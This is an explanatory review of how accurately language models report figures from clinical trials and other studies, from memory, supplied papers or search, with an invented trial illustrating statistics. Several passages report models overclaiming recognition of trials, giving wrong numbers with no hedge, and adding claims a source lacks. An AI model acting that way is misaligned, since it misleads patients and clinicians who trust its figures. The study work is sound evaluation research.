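# Reliability of language model answers to factual questions about specialist research data

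## The questions, the data and the ways an answer can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to write replies to prompts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and patients, doctors, students and researchers ask them what scientific studies have found. Many of these questions have a definite answer that someone could look up in a paper, a table or a trial registry, which is a public database where investigators record their plans and results. For example, a user might ask how many people took part in a named trial, what the investigators measured, how large the difference between the groups was, whether it was statistically significant, or what the investigators concluded.

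These questions are narrower than "should I take this drug?", so a grader can mark the answers right or wrong. Wrong answers are still hard to spot, because a ratio of 0.61 looks as plausible as 0.71 to someone who has not seen the paper, and some serious errors involve no false number.

### An invented trial

In a randomised trial, investigators assign participants to groups by chance, so that the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups. Before the trial starts, they name a primary outcome, which is the main result they will use to judge the treatment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard checklist for trial reports, sets out the minimum a report should contain so that readers can tell what the investigators did.

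In an invented trial, 200 patients receive a new drug and 200 others receive a placebo. The primary outcome is a heart attack within a year, which occurs in 30 of the treated patients and 42 of the controls. The risk is therefore 15% with the drug and 21% with the placebo.

An effect size measures how much two groups differ. For this trial the usual choice is the risk ratio, 15% divided by 21%, which is 0.71. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so 0.71 means a risk 29% lower. The same counts give a risk difference of 6 percentage points and an odds ratio of 0.66. The odds ratio differs from the risk ratio because odds compare the patients who had a heart attack with those who did not (30 to 170 against 42 to 158). Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook of the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, point out that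 a risk ratio means little without the underlying risk, because 0.75 fits both a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 4% to 3%. Outcomes on a scale, such as a depression score, need other measures. One is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread.

With only 400 patients, chance could easily have moved a few heart attacks from one group to the other. Statisticians express that imprecision with a confidence interval, which they compute for a ratio on the logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 0.714 is −0.336, and its standard error is √(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/42 − 1/200), or about 0.217. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 1.09.

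The 95% means that if researchers compute such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, on average 95% of the intervals will contain the true effect, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. People commonly misread it as the probability that the true effect lies between 0.47 and 1.09. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret such results. In one of those studies, about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that all six statements about an interval were false, although other researchers later criticised the questionnaire's method.

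The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect and every other assumption of the statistical model held. For the invented trial, it is about 0.12. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is not significant, which is consistent with its interval including 1. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect. If heart attacks had occurred in 300 of 2,000 treated patients and 420 of 2,000 controls, the risk ratio would still be 0.71, but the interval would run from 0.62 to 0.82 and p would be far below 0.001.

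A correct summary of the small trial would therefore be that treated patients had fewer heart attacks, that the best estimate is a 29% lower risk, and that the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to a slight increase.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | A wrong answer about the invented trial |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | "The risk ratio was 0.61." |
| Wrong direction | "Patients on the drug had more heart attacks." |
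| Non-significant result called significant | "The drug significantly reduced heart attacks." |
| "No significant difference" turned into "no effect" | "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks." |
| Wrong study | "The risk ratio was 0.90", a figure from a trial of another drug |
| Omitted study | "The only trial of the drug was inconclusive", although a larger one exists |

A model can give a correct figure but mislabel it. If it reports the odds ratio of 0.66 as a risk ratio, the reader will think the risk fell by 34% instead of 29%. Higgins and colleagues call this confusion "quite common" in published medical papers. In other answers, the figure itself is wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, about their own papers.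 One answer said a simulation and an experiment disagreed by as much as 16%, but the correct range was 1 to 14%.

Correct counts can also make the drug's effect appear reversed. Dividing the control group's risk by the treated group's gives a ratio of 1.4, and counting the patients who stayed free of heart attacks gives a ratio of 1.08. A reader who takes either figure for the drug's effect on heart attacks would see evidence of harm.

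*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a sentence can misrepresent the paper it cites. It treats altered numbers, reversed findings and swapped names as errors that a checker can find without understanding the text deeply. A checker needs more understanding to detect a finding stretched beyond what the study covered, or a citation that supports only half of a claim. Human authors make these mistakes too. A review of the medical literature, cited in the same paper, estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained some error and 11.9% a major one, so published medical writing does not meet a standard of perfect accuracy.

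The two errors about significance misrepresent an open question in opposite ways. Calling the invented result significant presents the question as a success, while turning "no significant difference" into "no effect" presents it as a failure. The first error is a form of spin, wording that makes a trial look more favourable than its data support. The second is wrong because the data fit a halved risk almost as well as they fit a useless drug. The p-value is about 0.10 for the hypothesis that the drug halves the risk and 0.12 for the hypothesis that it does nothing, and the interval from 0.47 to 1.09 rules out very little. To argue that a drug makes no meaningful difference, researchers need another method, such as the equivalence tests that Halsey (2025) describes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. They first decide which effects would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule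 out anything larger.

Scientists often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76 to 85% of such articles treated the finding as the absence of an effect, and that only 4 to 8% raised the possibility that the effect exists but the study failed to find it. In work that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% of Australian students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. Language models learn from published text, so their training data presumably contains the misreading more often than the correct reading.

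Naming the wrong study and leaving one out are errors in the choice of evidence. An omission is the hardest of the six errors to see, because every sentence in the answer can be true. If the model describes only the small trial and omits the one with 2,000 patients in each group, the reader gets accurate figures but the wrong overall picture. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots with web search for the primary studies on 20 medical questions. On average, a response cited 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had included on the same question.

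### Memory, supplied source and search

A model can answer a question in three ways, each open to different mistakes. To answer from memory, also called closed-book, the model relies on training alone, so it must have retained the figure and attached it to the right study. For a source-given answer, the user puts the paper, table or registry record into the prompt, and the model must find and read the right passage. To answer by search, the model must first find the right documents, so the answer also depends on the quality of the search.

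A model that does well at one of these tasks may do worse at another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately on recall, supplied documents and search, using general questions rather than questions about study results. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on recall and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. With supplied documents, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, 74.2% to 69.0%, although it trailed by 13 points on recall and 20 on search. Because the three tests use different questions, the difference between a model's recall and search scores does not measure how much search helps. The changes in ranking are more informative, and they show that a model's accuracy from memory is a poor guide to how well it will read a paper. These models have since been succeeded by newer ones, and any such score applies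 only to the model, date and task tested.

### Two kinds of doubt

The word "may" in an answer can express two kinds of doubt. The model may be uncertain of its own answer, for instance because it does not reliably recall whether the ratio was 0.71 or 0.61, or the studies themselves may leave the matter open, which is evidence uncertainty. A model given the paper can state the invented trial's ratio and interval with confidence, but it should still add that the trial does not settle whether the drug works. A model working from memory can be right to express doubt about its recall of a trial even when the trial's result is beyond dispute.

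Uncertainty in the evidence is also separate from the size of an effect, since a large effect can rest on evidence of very low certainty. In *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017), Cochrane Kidney and Transplant asks review authors to give each estimate together with the certainty of the evidence, graded high, moderate, low or very low. The "may" in an answer such as "the drug may reduce heart attacks" could be a faithful report of weak evidence or a sign that the model is guessing, and it warns the reader that the answer could be wrong only in the second case.

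### Counting silent errors

Every question put to a model ends in one of four outcomes. The answer is correct; it is wrong but carries a hedge or a warning; it is wrong and carries none, which makes it a silent error; or the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or replies that it does not know. The silent error rate is the number of silent errors divided by the number of all questions:

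silent error rate = silent errors ÷ (correct + wrong with a warning + silently wrong + abstained)

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) use the same denominator in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, a study of small models that turn spoken pizza orders into structured data. An unreadable output or a refusal alerts the restaurant, but a well-formed wrong order is silently wrong and goes to the kitchen. One output format got 85.8% of orders right and 10.3% silently wrong. Accuracy alone would not show that a terser format, which got 79.7% right, had a lower rate of silently wrong orders (8.3%) because more of its failures were visible.

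Many studies of factual answers calculate rates from the questions a model attempted instead of all the questions asked. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and reports the share of attempted answers that are correct. The share of wrong answers can rise among attempted questions while falling among all questions. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 general and specialist questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once with its subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models attempted 98.3% of the full questions, and 39.1% of those attempts were wrong. With the subject removed, they attempted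 only 66.3% and mostly asked for clarification on the rest, and 52.0% of the attempts were wrong. But as a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 34.5%.

Between 73 and 78% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so the silent error rate was about 30% for the full questions and 25% for the incomplete ones. This rate is the chance that someone who asks the model a question gets a wrong answer with no warning. Someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it needs the error rate among attempted answers instead.

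A model that refused every question would have a silent error rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of correct answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* suggests combining the two in a score that gives a point for each correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience test has a different denominator, the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

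All these rates depend on how graders classify answers. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but not "likely", and a looser rule would have counted fewer errors as silent. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the SimpleQA test, lists approximately correct numerical answers among the cases where automatic grading was unreliable. Anyone studying answers about research data has to decide whether "about 0.7" is correct for 0.71 before counting anything.

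### Trust and reliance

A silent error does harm only when someone acts on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes trust, a psychological willingness to be vulnerable, from reliance, which is behaviour. A busy doctor, for example, may distrust a chatbot but still copy its figure into a letter. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions that how often people agree with a model does not measure how much its advice influenced them, since some would have given the same answer without it.

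## Answers from memory about published studies

When a model answers from memory, it relies on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and has no stored copy of the papers to consult. In training, the model predicts each token of a text, such as a word, part of a word or group of digits, from the tokens before it. Each prediction error changes the parameters slightly.

A language model answers questions by the same kind of prediction. Suppose someone asks for the risk ratio in the invented trial from the previous section. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Once it has written "The risk ratio was 0.", the digits "71" get a high probability if "0.71" often appeared near the trial's name in its training text. If the figure was rare or absent, the probability is spread over ratios typical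 of trials of similar drugs, and the model writes one of them just as fluently.

### Which details a model retains

A model can reproduce some details of a study correctly and get others wrong, which researchers can test by checking each detail of a citation. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, which has training data up to June 2024, for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 citations, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described real papers with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist.

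Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often the paper appeared in the training text. As citations increased, titles and first authors improved first. Journal names and full author lists became reliable only for papers with around 1,000 citations or more, and volume and page numbers remained erratic even above that. The year was no more accurate for highly cited papers than for rarely cited ones. For a 2020 paper with more than 12,000 citations, the model got the title right but gave the year as 2023 and named the wrong journal. Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when the topic was active instead of recalling the paper's date.

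Study results probably follow the same pattern, although Niimi did not test them. Abstracts, reviews and news stories repeat what a trial was about and which treatment did better, while the exact confidence interval may appear only in the paper and a few tables. Niimi also found that the model sometimes merged similar records. In one case it combined a famous paper's authors with a title that belonged to none of their papers. A model could plausibly merge two similarly named trials of the same drug in the same way, giving the reader a real figure from the wrong study.

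Recognising a study can make a model more likely to give a wrong figure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. According to a review of the paper, the model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name can switch that default off even when the model lacks the detail in question.

### Getting the direction right without remembering the study

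General knowledge of a subject often suggests which way an effect went. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested models on findings from leading economics and finance journals. They gave the models the setting, treatment and outcome, and asked whether the study had reported a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, no significant effect or a mixed result. The best model answered correctly for about 84% of the economics findings.

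To test whether the models were remembering the papers, Lee and colleagues asked them to name the sources of 68 findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 78% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 for 27%. Neither model was noticeably better at identifying the direction of a finding when it could name the paper (the correlations were 0.01 and −0.08). Across all 19 models in the study, findings from heavily cited papers were no easier than the rest. These results suggest that much of the accuracy comes from inference, but they do not rule out memory, because a model may have absorbed a finding without being able to name its source.

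That inference works badly for studies that found no clear effect. Averaged over the 19 models and all the tasks, accuracy was 78% for positive effects, 64% for negative ones and 19% for non-significant results. Some tasks also showed the model a related finding, occasionally with the wrong direction of effect. If models have the same bias about medicine, a model that had never seen the invented trial would tend to answer that the drug reduced heart attacks, even though the trial found no significant effect.

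Models can estimate the size of an effect in the same way. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the registered plans of 655 trials, without their results, and asked for the risk difference in 878 comparisons between groups. The model's estimates had 57% less squared error than guessing the average effect every time. When Koyun hid the names and descriptions of the treatments, the reduction was still 46%, so most of the accuracy came from the condition, the patients and the outcome. However, the remaining text still contained clues about the treatments. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could guess the class of the hidden drug 45% of the time.

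These estimates are plausible but imprecise. They missed the registry's figure by 9.8 percentage points on average, which is more than the 6-point difference in the invented trial. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a range for each estimate that was supposed to contain the true figure 90% of the time, but only about 70% of the ranges did. Koyun could not establish whether memory of the results contributed to the estimates. Someone who asks a chatbot for a trial's result may get this kind of estimate, with nothing to distinguish it from a figure recalled from memory.

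### Recognising 675 cancer trials

Asking for something that no one could infer is a more direct test of memory. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) used the registry numbers of 675 phase 3 cancer trials, the large late-stage trials that usually come before a drug's approval. All had started after 2015 and posted results on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In October 2026, Fezzi showed four models the design of each trial, including the condition, treatments, main outcomes and eligibility criteria, but not its title, registry number or number of patients. Fezzi asked the models whether they recognised the trial and, if so, for its name, its registry number and whether it had been completed or stopped early.

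| Model | Claimed to recognise the trial | Gave the exact registry number | Remembered status correct, among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 69% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 63% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 43% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 46% | 72% |

A model can't work out the eight digits of a registry number from the trial's design, so a correct number is strong evidence that the model has retained the trial. Models recall these numbers but not the page numbers in Niimi's test, possibly because a trial's papers, abstracts and press releases all repeat its registry number in the same form.

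When asked whether they recognised a trial, the models answered yes for nearly every one, so a yes did little to separate the trials they could identify from the ones they could not. DeepSeek claimed to recognise the most trials, 671, but gave the right number for only 313 and had the lowest share of correct statuses. Some of the other claims may have been true, since a model can recognise a trial without recalling its number, but a user could not tell which.

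Of the 675 trials, 75% had been completed, so answering "completed" every time would match the registry about as often as DeepSeek's or GPT-5.5's answers from memory did. All four models still labelled stopped trials as stopped more often than chance would predict, but they also labelled too many trials as stopped. Of the trials that Claude labelled as stopped, 30% had been completed, and for DeepSeek the share was 53%.

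Part of this apparent memory may again be inference. When Fezzi asked the models to forecast whether trials would be completed, GPT-5.5 ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 84% of the time for the 675 trials, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 65% for 136 other trials whose status became final after the model's training data ended. The drop could be because the model had no memory of these outcomes or because these trials were harder to predict, and Fezzi leaves both explanations open.

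Completion status also doesn't show whether a treatment worked. A trial can run to its planned end and show that the drug has no effect, and the invented trial was completed without a significant result. In Fezzi's wider set of 2,366 trials, 434 had stopped early, and the registry gave lack of efficacy or futility as the reason for only 16% of those. Trouble recruiting patients was more common, at 28%. The audit therefore shows that models can identify many cancer trials and often report correctly how they ended, but it did not test whether models can recall hazard ratios or p-values.

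### Recalling an effect size

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues tested a model's memory of published results as part of a larger study, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026). The study covers 180 articles published between 2009 and 2018, mainly in psychology, economics and political science. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference for each paper and one of its claims, told it not to guess, and asked for the direction of the effect, the test statistic and the sample size. The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of its recalled effects, expressed as Cohen's d, came within 0.20 of the published value.

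A tolerance of 0.20 is generous, since it would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for a published value of 0.5, but a model could still fail by misremembering one number used to calculate the effect size. For a simple comparison of two groups, Cohen's d is roughly 2t/√df, where t is the test statistic and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of participants minus two. If a study of 100 people reported t = 2.5, then d is 0.51. A model that recalled the right t but thought the study had 400 participants would get 0.25, which is outside the tolerance. The sample of recalled papers is also very small. Even if all 14 produced a usable value, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 23%.

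The two tests may not measure the same ability, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Fezzi used recent cancer trials, which have public registry entries and often commercial sponsors who publicise them. Holtdirk and colleagues used a stratified sample of journal articles, many of which probably attracted little attention, although neither study measured how well known its material was. The cancer audit asked for a fixed label and a choice between two statuses, one of which was correct in three quarters of cases, while the social science test asked for a quantity that can take any value. The models and the wording also differed, and the instruction not to guess may help explain why Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to know 8% of the papers while the models in the cancer audit claimed to know 89 to 99% of the trials. The results fit the pattern in Niimi's citations, where models recall a study's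 identity much more readily than its numbers. No one has yet run both tests on the same studies, which would show how much of the gap comes from the precision of the answers required and how much from how well known the studies are.

Evidence from AI research suggests that how well a model remembers a paper depends on the paper's fame and date. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 top-ranked papers from a popular daily list and asked it to describe each paper's problem, method and findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, its summaries averaged 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December, presumably because few of the December papers were in the training data. A score above 50 for papers the model had mostly not seen also shows that a model can reconstruct much of a summary from a title. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) compared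 22 models and found that the more capable ones remembered more of the papers behind its questions.

### What the wrong values consist of

The tests so far show how often recall fails, but not where the wrong values come from. The best evidence on that is from a related subject, the rules Australian doctors must follow on prescribing, billing, vaccination and similar matters. For *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) wrote 142 questions about these rules, each with one checkable answer, and asked models to answer them with and without the text of the rule.

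In July 2026, ten models gave 571 wrong answers from memory. Epstein searched for the origin of the wrong values and could classify 153 of the answers. Of these, 66% gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that appears in no rule. The shares could differ for the other 418 answers, because invented values may be harder to trace than outdated ones. Still, many of the wrong answers had been correct at another time or place. On one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models that Epstein had tested by October were wrong, and 25 gave the earlier rule.

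The 66% figure does not carry over directly to trial results, because they do not expire as rules do. The closest equivalent to an expired rule is an interim analysis that is later followed by a final one. If the interim hazard ratio appears more often in a model's training data than the final one, the model would probably repeat the interim figure, and a reader who searched for it would find a real paper that appears to confirm it.

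By October, accuracy from memory ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models filled in a fixed form that let them decline but not hedge, so every wrong answer was a silent error. Silent errors occurred on 6.6% to 47.8% of questions, depending on the model. On five further questions where the official guideline contains no recommendation, the models gave one anyway in 82% of answers.

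Most of the errors disappeared when the model could see the rule. Of the 791 cases in which a model failed with the rule, without it, or both, 86% were wrong from memory and right with the text supplied. Web search also helped, raising all ten models' scores to between 84% and 95% in the July run. Epstein had written some questions so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, and had expected search to cause errors on them.

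Epstein wrote all the answer keys alone, and one of them was out of date, which is the error the test was designed to detect. It gave the duration of preventive treatment after rheumatic fever from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Until Epstein corrected the key in October, the benchmark marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current duration.

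## Answers read from a supplied paper or table

When Epstein supplied the source, it was the one rule that answered the question. A clinical trial paper is harder to use because it reports many outcomes, often at several times and for several groups of patients, and the model has to find the result the user asked for.

Most evidence on how reliably models answer from a supplied paper or table comes from tests of data extraction. In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a question and extract each one's details and results into a table. They may then combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Extraction is slow, so many teams have tested whether a model can do it, usually with the human reviewers' table as the answer key.

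### From the document to the answer

Suppose a user uploads the paper on the invented trial and asks for the risk ratio for heart attacks within a year. In many systems, software first converts the PDF to text. The model then has to find the outcome, the time point and the two groups, and either copy the published ratio or compute it from the counts.

Converting a paper into input for a model can remove the answer. If a system passes on only text, for instance, the model does not receive numbers that appear only in a graph. Some systems also pass on only part of the text. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, tested a system built at the UK Health Security Agency that cuts each paper into chunks and gives the model only those that seem relevant to the question. If those chunks do not contain the answer,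 the model cannot find it. This may be why the system failed to extract the time period of 7 of the 24 studies.

Extracting a result from a paper requires matching several facts correctly. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, questioned GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL about 52 papers from five sciences. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model returned. The average score was 0.70 for a study's sample size but 0.26 for pairs of variables, where the model had to name both the predictor and the outcome. It was 0.00 for complete records, which also included the statistical method, the effect size and any conditions. The paper separately reports that the models found 45% of the complete records in papers with up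 to five results and 32% in papers with more than 30. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with a score of zero, so the decline in papers with more results is more informative than the exact levels.

Many wrong answers combined details that were all in the paper. In 15.5% of the wrong pairs, the model swapped the predictor and the outcome. When the models read one paper at a time, 21.6% of the wrong records joined a real pair of variables to a method, effect size or condition from a different analysis. The equivalent error in the invented trial would be to give the six-month risk ratio as the one-year ratio.

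Models also do much better when someone has found the relevant passage for them. For *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), researchers gave four models 24 papers bearing on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. A human evaluator had identified 13 contradictions within these papers. With the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one, and the other two models found none. With only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The models probably struggled with the full papers because they had to notice a detail among everything else. The researchers instead blame the limit on how much text a model can process, but they had chosen models that could take in a whole paper. A short excerpt also makes the task easier because its selection is a clue that it contains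 something worth finding.

If the paper does not state the effect size, the model has to compute it. *AutoForest* (2026), which describes a system that prepares meta-analyses, lists the numbers required. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the model needs the number of events and the number of patients in each group. For an outcome on a scale, it needs each group's mean, standard deviation and size. In the invented trial, 30 of the 200 treated patients and 42 of the 200 patients in the other group had heart attacks. If the model divides the 30 heart attacks by the 190 treated patients who completed the treatment instead of all 200, it gets a risk ratio of 0.75 rather than 0.71, even though its arithmetic is correct.

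*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traced how such errors affected a final result in farming research. Six open-weight models extracted data from 90 papers on intercropping, which means growing two crops together. Dividing each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone gives a ratio, and the sum of the two ratios shows how efficiently the mixture uses land. An earlier meta-analysis had found that this sum rises when the two crops' growing seasons overlap less. In the data that people had collected from the same papers, the slope of that relationship was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.41).

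When given a single direct prompt, all six models produced data that correctly gave a positive slope, but the slope was generally too large. One model's data gave a slope of 0.295, which was almost exactly right, but the interval included zero, so a user would have wrongly concluded that the relationship was not significant. Lu and colleagues also tried dividing the work into stages or among several cooperating agents, which generally made the extraction worse. In a sample of eight papers that they checked by hand, the agents produced 15 records for a paper that contained two, and none for two other papers.

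A model can add claims that the source does not contain. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 ClinicalTrials.gov records for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for handling statistics and 2.29 for factual accuracy, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, so between 45 and 73% of the 51 summaries received the lowest score on that measure.

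An unsupported claim can still be true. A model might correctly explain how a drug works when the record does not mention it, but the reader can't tell which sentences report the trial. The estimate depends on 51 summaries and one person's judgement. Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries automatically, but those scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims, so they cannot show how common such claims were.

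### Why the accuracy figures differ so much

The review *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* found five studies of data extraction, with error rates from 4 to 31%. Other studies have produced a wider range. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 2 on ten randomised trials. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on studies behind a Japanese guideline for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) compared four models on registry records of brain stimulation trials.

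| Study | Model | Material | What counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 2 | 1,873 items from 10 trials | Agreement with the experts' extraction | 94.8% |
| Oami and colleagues, background data | ChatGPT-4o | 504 cells from 36 studies | About 80% or more of the information right | 81.6% |
| Oami and colleagues, outcome data | ChatGPT-4o | 208 cells from the same studies | Every number right | 64.4% |
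| Simmons and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 173 fields from 24 studies | No error, even a minor one | 42% |
| Young and colleagues | Four models from 2025 | Four descriptive fields in 67 registry records | Agreement with an expert, with synonyms allowed | 93.7–98.9% |

Claude 2's high score is partly due to careful preparation. Liu and colleagues wrote instructions for 58 kinds of item and revised them on three other trials until the model made no mistakes. Some items were easy, such as the aim of the study or whether participants had given consent. But the model also did well on results, getting all 58 effect estimates and all 57 event counts in each group correct.

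The model made 98 errors, 79 of them about numbers of participants. It correctly gave the number of people assessed for eligibility in 4 of 22 cases, and the number excluded before randomisation in 2 of 22. In 62% of the errors, the paper did not state the figure and the model failed to infer it. The published confidence interval for the overall score, 93.7 to 95.7%, is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 1,873 items, which came from only ten papers, were independent.

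In the sepsis study, all three models did worse on outcomes than on background details such as the study design and the participants. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 92.4% on background details and 80.7% on outcomes, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 90.2% and 27.8%. Part of the gap comes from the marking, because a background cell passed if about 80% of its information was right, while an outcome cell passed only if every number was right.

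Most of the outcome errors were also missing values. In the first of three sessions, ChatGPT-4o failed to extract 62 of the 208 outcome values and gave a wrong or invented value for 13. So only about 6% of the cells contained a false number, though the overall error rate was more than a third. A reader can see an empty cell and go back to the paper. But the study's definition of missing data would also cover a cell where the model wrote "not reported", which a reader might believe.

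Gemini's score of 27.8% reflects whether it filled in the form more than how well it read. Its score rose to 63.0% when Oami and colleagues asked it to review and improve its answer. The models were also inconsistent, with ChatGPT-4o giving matching outputs across the three sessions for only 44.8% of outcome data.

The 42% in the public health study reflects a strict standard and, for some fields, a mismatch between the question and the answer key. For outcomes, the model was asked what each study had monitored, but the key listed only the outcomes relevant to the reviewers' own review. Only 1 of 24 answers was fully accurate, although the reviewers considered 12 acceptable, meaning no worse than a mistake a human reviewer could reasonably make. For the time period, the model was asked for a duration ("e.g., 10 weeks"), but the key contained dates. Across all fields, 68% of the answers were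 acceptable, another 21% had major errors, and 1.2% contained invented information.

Claude 2, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them, so their scores are out of date. The marking rules and the wording of the questions would affect any model's scores.

### Registry records and expert judgement

The brain stimulation study shows how much a score can depend on wording. When Young and colleagues required identical text, pairs of models agreed on the target brain area in only 48.6% of cases, because one might write "M1" and another "primary motor cortex". When the researchers counted such synonyms as matches, agreement rose to 93.9%. The models agreed with the expert on the target 95.5% of the time.

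The models' highest score, 98.9%, was for whether a trial used brain stimulation at all. The researchers had selected the trials because they used it, so a model that always answered yes would have done about as well. All four models mislabelled the one trial that departed from the usual pattern. It combined non-invasive stimulation with electrodes implanted in the brain. Each model labelled it non-invasive while quoting the sentence that mentioned the implant, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

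These fields describe what the investigators planned, so the scores do not show how well the models read results. Only 19 of the 67 records gave the session length in a usable form, and only about eight gave the strength of the current. A user would need the paper to find the missing values.

Models can also be accurate when comparing two supplied lists. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, researchers built a system specifically to check outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov. The system had both versions of the record and compared the outcomes that investigators had registered in advance with those they later posted. It correctly identified 96.1% of the missing outcomes and 97.9% of the added ones.

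The breast cancer study set a harder task, which required judgement as well as copying. Its questions covered each paper's reliability, the strength of its evidence and whether its findings met set criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. For each paper, three experts from a group of seven answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge. The researchers added each model's answers to the experts' and measured whether agreement changed. Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano left overall agreement statistically indistinguishable from agreement among the experts alone. Adding either Gemini model lowered it, mainly because those models scored papers too generously. For example, they gave 8 and 10 out of 10 on the causation criteria to a paper that only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates.

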